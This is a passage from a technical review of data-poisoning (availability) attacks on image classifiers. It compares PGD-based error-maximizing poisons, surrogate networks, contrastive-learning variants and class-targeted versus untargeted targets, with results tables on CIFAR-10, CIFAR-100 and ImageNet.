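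| Change to the recipe | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25 |
| 100 steps | 9.87 |
| 50 steps | 16.53 |
| Budget of 4/255 | 40.14 |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 76.35 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 48.40 |
| Feature explosion loss | 83.26 |
| ResNet-50 surrogate | 9.71 |
| Small convolutional surrogate (ConvNet) | 10.05 |
| MobileNetV2 surrogate | 12.42 |
| VGG19 surrogate | 18.53 |
| Adversarially trained surrogate | 81.79 |
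| Random noise instead of an attack | 90.52 |

More steps make a stronger poison. Fifty are enough to bring the victim's accuracy most of the way down to chance, but far fewer are not. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues rebuilt the class-targeted version from the public code, 10 steps left 61.84 percent accuracy, 100 left 11.59 percent and 250 left 8.15 percent. The comparison is slightly uneven because they used a ResNet-50 surrogate for the two shorter runs and a ResNet-18 for the longest. Still, it helps explain why Huang and colleagues, who used 20 steps, had judged error-maximizing noise to be weaker than their own error-minimizing noise. Longer runs may help partly because, at a fixed step size, a short run can leave some of the perturbation budget unused.

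FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, works poorly as a poison. The victim keeps 76.35 percent accuracy even though FGSM changes every brightness value by the full 8/255, so the size of the change can't explain the failure. The attack follows the gradient at the clean image and never recomputes it. Random noise of the same size does even less damage.

The choice of loss also matters. The Carlini-Wagner loss is designed to raise the score of the runner-up class until the surrogate makes a mistake. Poisons made with it left a ResNet-18 with 48.40 percent accuracy, and other victims ranged from 19.25 percent for GoogLeNet to 59.82 percent for VGG19. This loss is probably less effective than cross-entropy because its goal is met once the surrogate makes an error, whereas the cross-entropy loss keeps growing as the surrogate becomes more confident in the wrong class. The feature explosion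 attack makes the surrogate's internal feature vector as long as possible without steering it toward any class. It barely works as a poison, so the perturbation evidently has to point toward another class as well as distort the features.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that an attack that fools other networks more often does not always make a better poison. They measured how often four networks trained on clean data misclassified the poisoned images. Their 250-step PGD images fooled these networks 91.70 percent of the time on average. An attack that also recolored and warped the images fooled them 91.13 percent of the time, but a victim trained on its images kept 80.00 percent clean accuracy. Images from a PGD variant with momentum fooled the four networks only 38.12 percent of the time, yet cut the victim's accuracy to 12.36 percent. Within plain PGD, both the fooling rate and the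 damage to the victim's accuracy increased with the number of steps.

The poison's effectiveness depends less on the surrogate's architecture. Every clean-trained surrogate in the table takes the victim below 19 percent accuracy. The ResNet-18 surrogate does best, but its advantage doesn't come from matching the victim, since in Fowl and colleagues' workshop tests it was the best surrogate for all five victim architectures. A VGG19 victim, for instance, kept 10.98 percent accuracy on the poison from ResNet-18 and 20.88 percent on the poison from VGG19. The poisoner therefore loses little by not knowing the victim's architecture.

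How the surrogate was trained matters much more. With an adversarially trained surrogate, the victim keeps 81.79 percent accuracy. An attack on such a network has few non-robust features to exploit, as in Ilyas and colleagues' relabeling experiment with a robust network. This result is the clearest evidence of any ablation that the poison works mainly through non-robust features.

Differentiable augmentation is a minor refinement. Fowl and colleagues tested it with SignAdam, an optimizer that performed about as well as PGD. The ResNet-18 victim reached 6.17 percent accuracy with augmentation and 6.96 percent without it. For the other four architectures, the difference was at most about 1.5 percentage points.

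### Frozen and alternating surrogates

Some papers give a different formula for error-maximizing noise. In *SoK*, their 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues write it as

$$\max_{\delta}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

and explain that the surrogate updates θ on the perturbed data. They list Fowl and colleagues' poison under this formula, but in that method the surrogate trains once, on clean images, and then never changes. Liu and colleagues describe it correctly as using a fixed, pretrained surrogate. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' formulas also define the parameters by training on perturbed data, although they computed their own poisons on networks trained on clean CIFAR-10.

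The two formulations have quite different objectives. The inner minimum in the max-min problem is the lowest training loss that any network can reach on the perturbed images, so the problem's ideal solution is a dataset that no network can fit. Deep networks can fit almost any dataset, which leaves little to maximize. Adversarial poisons do their damage through what the victim learns while fitting them, and they don't prevent it from fitting them. In the workshop paper, a ResNet-18 reached 99.99 percent accuracy on the poisoned training images.

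Trying to solve the max-min problem by alternately updating the perturbations and the surrogate would probably make the surrogate more robust, because the process is close to adversarial training. If the poisoner pushes a dog image toward "cat" and the surrogate then trains on the result with the label "dog", the surrogate learns to resist that perturbation and the poisoner has to look for another. The 81.79 percent result suggests that perturbations made on a more robust surrogate would be weak poisons.

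Zhang and colleagues also count targeted attacks as error-maximizing, because lowering the loss on a wrong label "effectively maximizes the classification error". This is only roughly true, since in the linear example the step toward "truck" raises the loss on "dog" from 0.70 to 0.78, while the untargeted step raises it to 0.90.

### A version for contrastive learning

If ordinary supervised training fails, a victim could try contrastive learning, which doesn't need labels at first. It trains a network to give two randomly altered copies of the same image similar features, and different images dissimilar features. The victim then uses labels to train a single linear layer that predicts classes from those features.

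Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, found that most poisons offer little protection against contrastive learning. The contrastive method SimCLR reached 91.3 percent accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10. With ten poisons designed for supervised learning, including error-minimizing noise, it still reached 86.1 to 90.6 percent. Fowl and colleagues' poisons lowered accuracy much further, to 48.4 percent in the class-targeted version and 41.5 percent in the untargeted one.

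To strengthen these poisons, Wang and colleagues developed augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP). AAP keeps the frozen surrogate but replaces the mild flips and crops with the stronger alterations typical of contrastive learning: crops resized to the full frame, random color changes and conversion to grayscale. The poisoner applies these alterations while training the surrogate and at every PGD step, with a strength s between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues use s = 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for their other datasets. The class-targeted version pushes images of class i toward class i + 1. Each of the 250 PGD steps changes a brightness value by 0.08/255, so reaching the limit of 8/255 takes at least 100 steps.

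AAP never computes a contrastive loss. Wang and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because a supervised network trained with these alterations behaves somewhat like a contrastive one. When they trained a ResNet-18 this way, its contrastive loss fell along with its supervised loss. They also proved that an upper bound on the contrastive loss falls with the supervised loss in a simplified model with unit-length features, a squared-error loss and a square, invertible linear classifier. The bound holds with high probability when the supervised loss is small. They acknowledge that it is loose, so the experiments are better evidence.

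The figures below are clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The last column gives the victim's best result across supervised learning and four contrastive methods, which is the fairest measure if the victim can try them all.

| Training set | Supervised | SimCLR | Victim's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.5 | 91.3 | 95.5 |
| Class-targeted poison | 9.5 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| Class-targeted AAP | 9.2 | 39.1 | 43.3 |
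| Untargeted poison | 9.6 | 41.5 | 44.0 |
| Untargeted AAP | 29.7 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

On CIFAR-10, class-targeted AAP does more damage to contrastive learning than the ordinary poison does, and no less to supervised learning. The victim's best result is lowest under untargeted AAP, but that poison does 20 points less damage to supervised training than its ordinary version. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs in 100 classes, class-targeted AAP lowers SimCLR's accuracy from 48.9 to 43.8 percent but lets supervised accuracy rise from 11.5 to 29.8 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that very strong alterations make the perturbations harder to compute.

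Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the resized crops. Without any of the three stronger alterations, the class-targeted poison left SimCLR with 52.3 percent accuracy. Adding only the crops lowered this to 44.9 percent, while adding only color changes or only grayscale made almost no difference. Adding all three lowered accuracy to the 39.1 percent shown in the table.

AAP also takes fairly little compute. Wang and colleagues generated it for CIFAR-10 in 2.2 hours on one GPU, compared with 8.5 to 48 hours for three attacks that optimize a contrastive loss directly.

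These results are for a victim who also trains the final linear layer on poisoned images. When Wang and colleagues trained that layer on clean images instead, accuracy partly recovered. The contrastive network had still learned features that separated the classes, but a linear layer fitted to poisoned images could not use them on clean ones.

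## What a network learns from adversarial poisons

Fowl and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch between features and labels, like the one in Nakkiran's renamed training set. When PGD pushes a photograph of a dog toward "cat", the image keeps the label "dog" but contains non-robust features of cats. The victim network learns to associate cat features with the label "dog", so it classifies clean images of cats as dogs.

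During training, the visible dog and the faint cat features both predict the label, so the victim could in principle ignore the perturbation and learn what dogs look like. The two cues predict different labels only on clean photographs. A clean picture of a dog has a dog's shape and a dog's non-robust features, but the victim has learned to associate those non-robust features with whichever class the poisoner pushed toward "dog". The victim's clean accuracy therefore roughly measures how much it relies on the visible object.

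### Why accuracy can fall below chance

Random guessing would label about 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images correctly, give or take 30 or so. Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18 victim labels about 625 correctly, an accuracy of 6.25 percent. Neither chance nor a failure to learn can explain a shortfall that large.

A small example with invented numbers shows where the shortfall comes from. Suppose we run an untargeted attack on 100 images from each of three classes. The attack matrix below shows how many images of each true class the attack pushes into each wrong class.

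| True class, also the label | Pushed to dog | Pushed to cat | Pushed to truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Cat | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Truck | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The victim trains on 140 images with cat features, of which 90 are labeled "dog", 50 "truck" and none "cat". If it relied only on the perturbations, it would classify clean cats as dogs, and clean dogs and trucks as cats. It would get every image wrong, while random guessing would get a third of them right.

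In general, if A is the attack matrix and the classes are equal in size, the chance that an image with the features of class j has the label i is

$$P(\text{label } i \mid \text{features of } j)=\frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_k A_{kj}}$$

For the correct answer (i = j), the numerator counts only the images on which the attack failed. The better the attack works, the more the poisoned data count against the true class, so a network trained on them can do worse than random guessing, which picks the true class one time in ten.

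Real victim networks score above zero, presumably because they still use some of the visible content of the images. A VGG19 victim scored 10.98 percent, slightly above chance, so a poison can work in this way without pushing accuracy below chance.

### Training succeeds on the poison and fails on the originals

One simpler explanation is that the perturbations stop the victim from learning at all, which was the aim of TensorClog. Fowl and colleagues checked this by testing each victim on its poisoned training images and on the unperturbed versions of those images. The figures are accuracy in percent.

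| Victim | Poisoned training images | Same images, unperturbed | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.95 | 10.98 | 10.98 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.99 | 6.16 | 6.25 |
| GoogLeNet | 99.99 | 6.80 | 7.03 |
| DenseNet121 | 99.99 | 7.06 | 7.16 |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.94 | 6.15 | 6.11 |

Every victim fits the poison almost perfectly, so training works. The table also rules out ordinary overfitting. A network that had memorized its training pictures would do better on the originals of those pictures than on pictures it had never seen, but these victims do equally badly on both. Their accuracy therefore depends on whether the perturbation is present.

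Fowl and colleagues describe the result as a duality. Subtracting δ from the poisoned image x + δ gives back the original, and that change is also within the budget of 8/255. The original photograph is therefore an adversarial example for the victim, just as the poisoned image was for the surrogate, although no one has to attack the victim to produce it.

The size of the change doesn't explain the failure either. Random noise with the same budget of 8/255 lowers a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by only about four points. Evidently, a victim network can tolerate a difference of that size between training and test images if the difference has no pattern it can learn.

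### Errors that follow the attack

If the victim has learned to associate real features with the wrong labels, its mistakes should be predictable. Fowl and colleagues tested this with the class-targeted poison that pushes images of class i toward class i + 3. They compared a heatmap of the surrogate's predictions on the poisoned images with one of the victim's predictions on clean test images and found that the patterns matched.

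By the mechanism above, the victim should learn the reverse of the poison's class mapping. This poison pushes airplanes toward "cat" but leaves their label as "airplane", so the victim should learn to link cat features with that label and call clean cats airplanes. Likewise, it should call clean dogs birds and clean ships dogs. Nakkiran's renaming argument gives the same reversal for a shift of one class.

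Poorly trained networks usually confuse things that look alike, such as cats and dogs, so a network that calls cats airplanes has learned something specific from the poison. A relabeling experiment by Kumano and colleagues provides an estimate of how often a victim should make the predicted mistake. They used max-norm perturbations to push each image toward the next class in the list, and a network trained on the relabeled images classified 51.5 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. A victim trained on the same images with their true labels restored should therefore give about half of all clean photographs the wrong label predicted for their class.

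The heatmaps come from a class-targeted poison, whereas the numbers for fit and relabeling come from the untargeted one. Both work by the same mechanism, but the untargeted attack spreads each class over several wrong classes, so its effect on the victim's errors should be harder to see.

### Relabeling the poison

The most direct test changes only the poison's labels, not its pixels. Fowl and colleagues relabeled each poisoned image with the class the surrogate assigned to it, so a dog altered to be classified as "cat" was labeled "cat". They tried "one-hot" labels, which name a single class, and soft labels, which give the surrogate's probability for every class. The last column is a control with different images. All figures are clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

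| Victim | Poison, one-hot labels | Poison, soft labels | House numbers, one-hot labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.95 | 75.88 | 31.13 |
| ResNet-18 | 78.98 | 75.69 | 30.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 77.72 | 73.57 | 40.71 |
| DenseNet121 | 78.55 | 70.26 | 40.31 |
| MobileNetV2 | 74.33 | 69.46 | 34.18 |

Relabeling the poisoned images raises the ResNet-18's accuracy from 6.25 to 78.98 percent. The images must therefore contain much information that helps with clean photographs, but the true labels attach it to the wrong classes. The workshop paper describes the relabeled images as almost as good for training as clean ones. That is too generous, since the ResNet-18 is more than 15 points less accurate when trained on them than when trained on clean images.

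This recovery was larger than the one Ilyas and colleagues reported for their random-target set, though they used a different budget. With max-norm perturbations and random targets, Kumano and colleagues got 77.2 percent, close to Fowl and colleagues' figure.

The information could still be in the new labels, which came from a surrogate trained on correctly labeled photographs. The labels it assigns to any set of images partly reveal its decision boundaries, and a new network might reconstruct those boundaries from the labels without learning anything from the perturbations.

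Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network trained only on incorrectly labeled images can still classify many test images correctly. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 for two passes over CIFAR-10, which gave it 63.1 percent test accuracy, and ran it on the training images. Wallace kept only the 18,768 images it misclassified, labeled them with its incorrect predictions, and trained a new ResNet-18 on them. The new network had seen no correct labels and no perturbations, but it reached 49.7 percent test accuracy.

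Ilyas and colleagues explained in their reply how a network can learn useful associations from wrong labels. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". The label is wrong, but it reflects the green background in the picture. A second network trained on this mistake learns the same association, which is often right for real frogs.

In a more extreme case, Wallace used a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothing with these labels recognized digits with 91.04 percent accuracy.

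Fowl and colleagues' control follows the same idea. They used the CIFAR-10 surrogate to label images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and trained victims on the result. SVHN has no useful pictures of cats or trucks, so anything a victim learns about CIFAR-10 must come from the surrogate's labels. The ResNet-18 victim reached 30.19 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Leaked decision boundaries therefore account for part of the recovery. Training on the relabeled poison raises the ResNet-18 69 points above the 10 percent accuracy expected by chance, and the control reproduces 20 of those points. For GoogLeNet, the control reproduces 31 of 68. Fowl and colleagues take the remaining gap as confirmation that the poisoned images contain useful features with the wrong labels.

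The control probably understates the leakage. Photographs of house numbers are very unlike CIFAR-10 images, so the surrogate's predictions on them give little information about its decision boundaries near cats and dogs. Wallace's 49.7 percent came from CIFAR-10 images labeled by a much weaker network.

But leakage from labels can't be the whole explanation. Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fool only one network. Those images also came from CIFAR-10, and their labels also matched the attacked network's predictions, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. Ilyas and colleagues made this point in their reply to Wallace, arguing that the distillation account doesn't explain why networks learn from examples made with ordinary PGD but not from Nakkiran's.

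Four of the five victims did worse with soft labels than with one-hot labels, which is also a small puzzle for that account. Soft labels contain more of the surrogate's output, so they should help a network that is copying the surrogate.

The image a perturbation is added to also seems to affect what a network learns from it. Networks learned nothing about CIFAR-10 from perturbations added to random noise. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from natural images for a network to extract features that work on both.

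### The off-manifold explanation

Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, since almost any random choice of 3,072 brightness values looks like static. Researchers often picture that part as a thin, curved surface, called the natural image manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie close to this surface but off it. If so, an ordinary network does badly on them because it has fitted only points on the surface. A poisoned network would do badly on clean photographs because all its training images lie off the surface.

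Random noise is a fair test of the simplest version of the idea. If the surface has k dimensions around an image and the whole space has n, a random perturbation has on average only k/n of its squared length along the surface. If k is 100, an arbitrary figure that seems generous, and n is 3,072, that is about 3 percent. Random noise therefore moves an image almost straight off the surface, yet it lowers the victim's accuracy by only four points.

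A defender of the hypothesis could answer that adversarial perturbations of one class may all leave the surface in a similar direction, which a network can learn, whereas random noise has no shared direction. That would explain why the victim fails on clean images, but not why it makes the particular errors that the attack matrix predicts, or why the same images become useful once they have new labels.

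Nakkiran's construction comes closer to separating the two explanations. Nakkiran thinks of the gradient that PGD follows as having two components. One lies along the manifold and adds real features of the target class. For example, pushing an image of a dog toward "airplane" makes it bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. The other component is random and points off the manifold. The extra networks in the loss are meant to cancel the feature component.

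The resulting images still fooled the surrogate network, but with their true labels they should make only a weak poison. They would make a strong one if fooling the surrogate from off the manifold were enough. However, Nakkiran never measured where the manifold was, so the division into components is an interpretation of the method.

Nobody knows how to make that measurement reliably for photographs. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) avoids the difficulty by using Squiggles, a family of artificial datasets whose generating process is known, so the true label of any point on the manifold can be computed. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses data that lie on spheres. Its attack runs PGD for up to 1,000 steps and rescales the point after each step to keep its distance from the center fixed, so any error it finds is on the manifold.

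For more realistic images, researchers have to approximate the manifold with a generative model. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, a 2018 paper, reports that regular adversarial examples leave the manifold. It also reports adversarial examples on the manifold, some of which make meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten character. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, approximate on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones.

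Adversarial poisons may well lie off the manifold, but this doesn't conflict with the feature account as directly as Fowl and colleagues' framing implies. A perturbation can move a photograph off the manifold and still add features of another class. The relabeling results show that the added features matter, whether or not the images lie on the manifold.

It is still unclear what features a network learns from adversarial poisons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats them as shortcuts tied to one way of training, while *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) describes the effect of poisons as a loss of mutual information. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) is part of a line of geometric work that starts from how close decision boundaries are to ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs,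 They Are Superposition* notes that researchers still have no consensus on the basic mechanism.

The experiments also do not explain why the victim relies so heavily on the perturbations when the visible object predicts the label equally well. Attack strength is part of the reason, since victims keep far more of their accuracy when the poisoner runs only a few PGD steps.

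## When a fixed wrong class works better than any wrong class

Fixing the wrong class in advance makes little difference on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget but a very large difference on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues compared untargeted and class-targeted poisons at two budgets. The figures are a ResNet-18 victim's clean accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Budget | No poison | Untargeted | Class-targeted |
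|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 66.56 | 45.07 | 3.57 |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 66.56 | 36.63 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 94.56 | 40.14 | 23.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.56 | 6.25 | 7.25 |

On ImageNet, fixing the target class lowers the victim's accuracy far more than doubling the perturbation budget does. The class-targeted poison at 4/255 leaves about a tenth of the accuracy that the untargeted one leaves at 8/255. The untargeted poison isn't clearly better than the older gradient-alignment attack, which left 37.58 percent accuracy. The victim in that older test trained for 40 passes over the data instead of the 100 used for the table, and a class-targeted poison left 1.57 percent after 40 passes. Even the strongest ImageNet poison doesn't push accuracy below chance, which is 0.1 percent.

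On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the class-targeted poison lowers accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points more than the untargeted one on all five victim architectures. At 8/255 the results are mixed. The class-targeted poison is stronger against VGG19, where accuracy falls to 7.03 percent instead of 10.98, and slightly stronger against DenseNet121. The untargeted poison is about one point stronger against ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, and the two are equally strong against GoogLeNet. Average accuracy across the five victims is effectively tied, at 6.9 percent for class-targeted and 7.5 percent for untargeted.

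Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute the 6.25 percent figure to the class-targeted poison, but Fowl and colleagues' table lists it for the untargeted one. The 8.15 percent that Sandoval-Segura's group got with their own copy of the class-targeted poison was therefore closer to the original result than they thought.

Wang and colleagues, who developed AAP, found the same tie on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also tested CIFAR-100, which has the same number and size of training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The victim reached 77.4 percent accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-100, 42.7 percent with the untargeted poison, and 3.2 percent with the class-targeted one. This is better evidence than the ImageNet result that the number of classes matters, because ImageNet also has larger images and many more of them. But CIFAR-100 has fewer images per class than CIFAR-10, 500 instead of 5,000, which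 might contribute to the gap.

The class-targeted version can also work better with ten classes. With AAP, which adds stronger image alterations, it beat the untargeted version on CIFAR-10 at every budget. The figures are again clean accuracy after supervised training, in percent.

| Budget | Untargeted AAP | Class-targeted AAP |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.6 | 50.7 |
| 4/255 | 58.5 | 19.7 |
| 6/255 | 44.2 | 12.3 |
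| 8/255 | 29.7 | 9.2 |

The untargeted poison is stronger against contrastive learning. SimCLR reached 11.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the untargeted poison and 25.6 percent with the class-targeted one. But a victim who could choose the training method would still do better on the untargeted set, where ordinary supervised training reaches 42.7 percent, than on the class-targeted set, where the best result was 28.8 percent.

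### Variation between untargeted runs

Untargeted poisons are also less reliable. Fowl and colleagues report that some untargeted sets perform much worse than others, depending on the perturbation PGD starts from. They suspect that this starting point strongly affects which wrong class an image moves toward. A class-targeted attack fixes that class in advance.

The untargeted figures in their tables come from one of their better poisoned datasets, and they don't report how many datasets they made or how widely the results varied. The 6.25 percent figure has a margin of 0.17 points, but this can't include variation between poisons if all the victims trained on one selected dataset. A typical untargeted poison is presumably weaker than the published one, so the tables understate the average advantage of fixing the target. The tie on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 probably doesn't come only from picking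 a good run, since Wang and colleagues found it too.

Fowl and colleagues point out that a poisoner who owns the clean data can legitimately select the best run. The poisoner would make several poisoned copies, train a trial victim model on each and release the copy that did the most damage. This is practical on CIFAR-10 but takes a lot of compute on ImageNet. It doesn't suit a platform that perturbs each picture as it arrives, because the platform can't wait to see how the complete set performs. Wang and colleagues made untargeted AAP only on CIFAR-10, citing the instability, so they have no untargeted results for datasets with more classes.

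### The concentration hypothesis

Fowl and colleagues suggest that the large number of classes explains the ImageNet result. An untargeted attack may push most images into relatively few wrong classes, a pattern they call a concentrated attack matrix. Images with many different labels would then contain the same injected features. Those features would do little to help predict the label, so the victim would learn from the visible object instead. With a class-targeted attack, the injected features of each class always appear with one particular wrong label, so the victim can use them to predict that label during training.

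A hypothetical example, not from the paper, shows how much concentration can matter. Suppose a dataset has four classes of equal size: dog, cat, bird and truck. An untargeted attack pushes all dogs, cats and trucks toward "bird", and all birds toward "cat". Three quarters of the images now contain injected bird features, and the other quarter contain injected cat features.

Mutual information measures how much the injected feature F reduces uncertainty about the label Y. In bits, it is

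$$I(F;Y)=H(F)-H(F\mid Y)$$

where H(F) is the uncertainty about the feature, and H(F | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. In this example the label determines the feature completely, so H(F | Y) is zero and

$$I(F;Y)=\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{4}{3}+\tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4\approx 0.81\text{ bits}$$

Identifying one of four equally common classes takes 2 bits. A permutation that pushes dogs toward "cat", cats toward "bird", birds toward "truck" and trucks toward "dog" supplies both bits. With 1,000 equally common classes, a permutation supplies log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

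A victim that used only the injected features could fit just half of the concentrated set. It would correctly label every image with cat features as "bird". For an image with bird features, it could only guess among "dog", "cat" and "truck", and would be right a third of the time. To fit the remaining images, it would have to learn what dogs, cats and trucks look like, which is what the poisoner wants to prevent. With the permutation, it can fit every image without using the visible object.

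More generally, if an attack pushes images from N equally large classes into only m wrong classes, the injected features alone can predict at most m/N of the training labels. If an attack pushed images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes into only 50 of them, the victim model would have to learn at least 95 percent of the labels from something else.

Concentration may also limit which clean images the victim misclassifies. In the four-class example, the attack never injects dog or truck features, so the victim doesn't learn to associate them with a wrong label. It should therefore be less likely to misclassify a clean dog than a clean cat or bird.

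Mutual information measures how useful the injected features are for predicting the training labels, not how much harm they do. The features of an ordinary photograph can also supply the full 2 bits, and a network that learns from them classifies clean images correctly.

Another experiment by Fowl and colleagues shows how much a network can learn about a class when the target is fixed. They took a class-targeted CIFAR-10 poison, gave each image the label of its target class and removed every picture of a cat. The only images labeled "cat" were then airplanes that the attack had pushed toward that class. A network trained on this set still recognized clean cats, although it had never seen one. It failed on clean frogs and tended to call them trucks. Removing the cat pictures had removed the only images with injected frog features, and the pictures of frogs were labeled "truck".

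### Where untargeted attacks send images

Fowl and colleagues offer concentration as a hypothesis, with indirect evidence. Their one heatmap of an untargeted attack shows the images well spread over the wrong classes, and they suggest that this spread is important for a successful poison. They don't show a heatmap for any of the weaker runs or for the untargeted attack on ImageNet, so readers can't check whether the weak poisons were the concentrated ones.

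Some evidence comes from attacks at test time. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 validation images that seven networks all classified correctly and made from them 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one under attack. In 71 percent of cases, the wrong answer was one of the five classes that ranked highest for the original image. Errors also tended to stay among related animals. When the original showed a dog or other canine, 84.6 percent of the wrong answers were other canine classes. Canines make up 130 of the 1,000 classes, so a wrong class chosen at random would be another canine about 13 percent of the time.

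These results show that errors often fall on nearby classes, but not that a few classes receive most of the images. The experiment also differs from an untargeted poison. The PGD budget was 38/255, almost five times the usual one. The attack steered each image toward a selected class on one network, and Ozbulak and colleagues then recorded how a different network classified the result.

Targeting nearby classes can still preserve most of the label information. If each ImageNet class spread its images evenly over four neighboring classes and also received images from four, the injected features would supply log₂(1,000/4), or about 8 of the possible 10 bits. If canine images instead spread evenly over all 130 canine classes, the features would show only that the label was some kind of canine, which is about 2.9 bits. The victim would have to learn the differences between breeds from the visible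 animals.

An untargeted attack can therefore lose information even if no class receives an unusual share of the images. H(F) falls when many classes share a target, and H(F | Y) rises when images of a single class scatter over several targets. Fowl and colleagues' hypothesis is about shared targets, but scattering would also make the injected features less useful to the victim. Publishing the full attack matrix for ImageNet would show how much each effect contributes.

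Similarity between the true class and the wrong class probably doesn't explain the weak ImageNet result on its own. ImageNet's standard class list places related classes together, with 118 dog breeds in a row. Fowl and colleagues' shift of three places therefore pushes almost every breed toward another breed, but it reduces accuracy to 1.45 percent.

### Random targets

If the poisoner chooses a random wrong class for each image, the injected features are almost useless for predicting the label. Bird features, for example, would appear equally often with every label except "bird". They would supply log₂(N/(N − 1)) bits of information about the label, which is 0.15 bits for ten classes and 0.0014 bits for 1,000. The hypothesis therefore predicts a weak poison on CIFAR-10 and an even weaker one on ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues' random-target set doesn't test this, because they labeled each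 image with its target class.

The closest direct test is by Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*. They compared five ways of choosing the target on CIFAR-10:

- a random class for each image
- the class the surrogate considered least likely for that image
- the wrong class it considered most likely for that image
- the next class in the list
- a swap between neighbors in the list, such as airplane with automobile and bird with cat

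Random, least likely and most likely targets failed to poison the victim. Only targets fixed for a whole class worked, reducing the victim's accuracy under attack from about 50 percent to between 30 and 35 percent. Wang, Wang and Wang concluded that the poison needs a "consistent label bias", meaning that all images of one class move toward the same wrong class and different classes have different targets.

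Targeting the most likely wrong class failed, and an untargeted attack also tends to push each image toward the wrong class that the surrogate rates most likely. Targeting the least likely class failed too, so the weakness doesn't seem to come from choosing targets that are too near or too far. In both methods, the target varies from image to image.

This experiment used adversarial training for both the surrogate and the victim, with a poison budget of 32/255. It measured the victim's accuracy on test images under a fresh attack, not on clean images. The result supports the idea that consistent targets matter, but it can't show how accurate a victim would be after ordinary training on a random-target poison. Fowl et al. and Wang et al. tested only untargeted and fixed-target attacks, so their results don't show this either.

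Tao and colleagues offer indirect evidence from ordinary training. They designed their poisons to add non-robust features "correlated consistently with a specific label". Their class-targeted poison left a ResNet-18 with 15.70 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy fell to 9.40 percent when they added the same adversarial perturbation to every image of a class, presumably because a more uniform perturbation is easier for a network to recognize. Both versions fix the target by class, so the comparison suggests that consistency helps but doesn't test random targets.

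### Several classes with the same target

The clearest prediction of the concentration hypothesis concerns many-to-one targets. Suppose the poisoner pushes nine CIFAR-10 classes toward "bird" and the birds toward "cat". Each class has a fixed target, but the injected features supply only 0.47 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the label. With 1,000 classes, the same arrangement would supply about 0.01 bits. If concentration is what weakens untargeted poisons, this class-targeted poison should be weak too.

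None of these papers tests a poison in which different classes share a target. Fowl and colleagues rule this out by requiring the target map to be a permutation, and both of the class-level maps that Wang, Wang and Wang found effective are permutations too. Their results therefore support giving all images of one class the same target, but don't show whether different classes need different targets.

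A direct test would keep the surrogate, budget and number of PGD steps fixed while gradually increasing the number of classes that share each target. If the ten CIFAR-10 classes were split into five pairs, with one target per pair, the target would give 2.32 bits of information about the label, and the victim could fit at most half of the labels from the injected features alone. If victims trained on that set were about as inaccurate as those trained on a full permutation, concentration would be a poor explanation.

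### Similar and dissimilar targets

If the attack always succeeds and the classes are equally large, every permutation of the classes supplies the same amount of label information, so the hypothesis gives no reason to prefer pushing cats toward "dog" or toward "truck". The choice could still matter in practice, because a similar class is usually easier to reach with a small perturbation, while the features of a dissimilar class might mislead the victim model more.

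Wang, Wang and Wang compared four permutations using their finished method, ADVIN, which alternates between adversarially training the surrogate and updating the perturbations. They judged which classes were similar from a confusion matrix, which shows how often a network mistakes one class for another. The victim again used adversarial training, and the poison budget was 32/255. The figures are percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

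| Target | Clean images | Images under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 85.14 | 51.71 |
| Next class in the list | 56.52 | 0.57 |
| Swap between neighbors in the list | 54.92 | 2.96 |
| Swap between similar classes | 63.69 | 7.92 |
| Swap between dissimilar classes | 55.91 | 5.95 |

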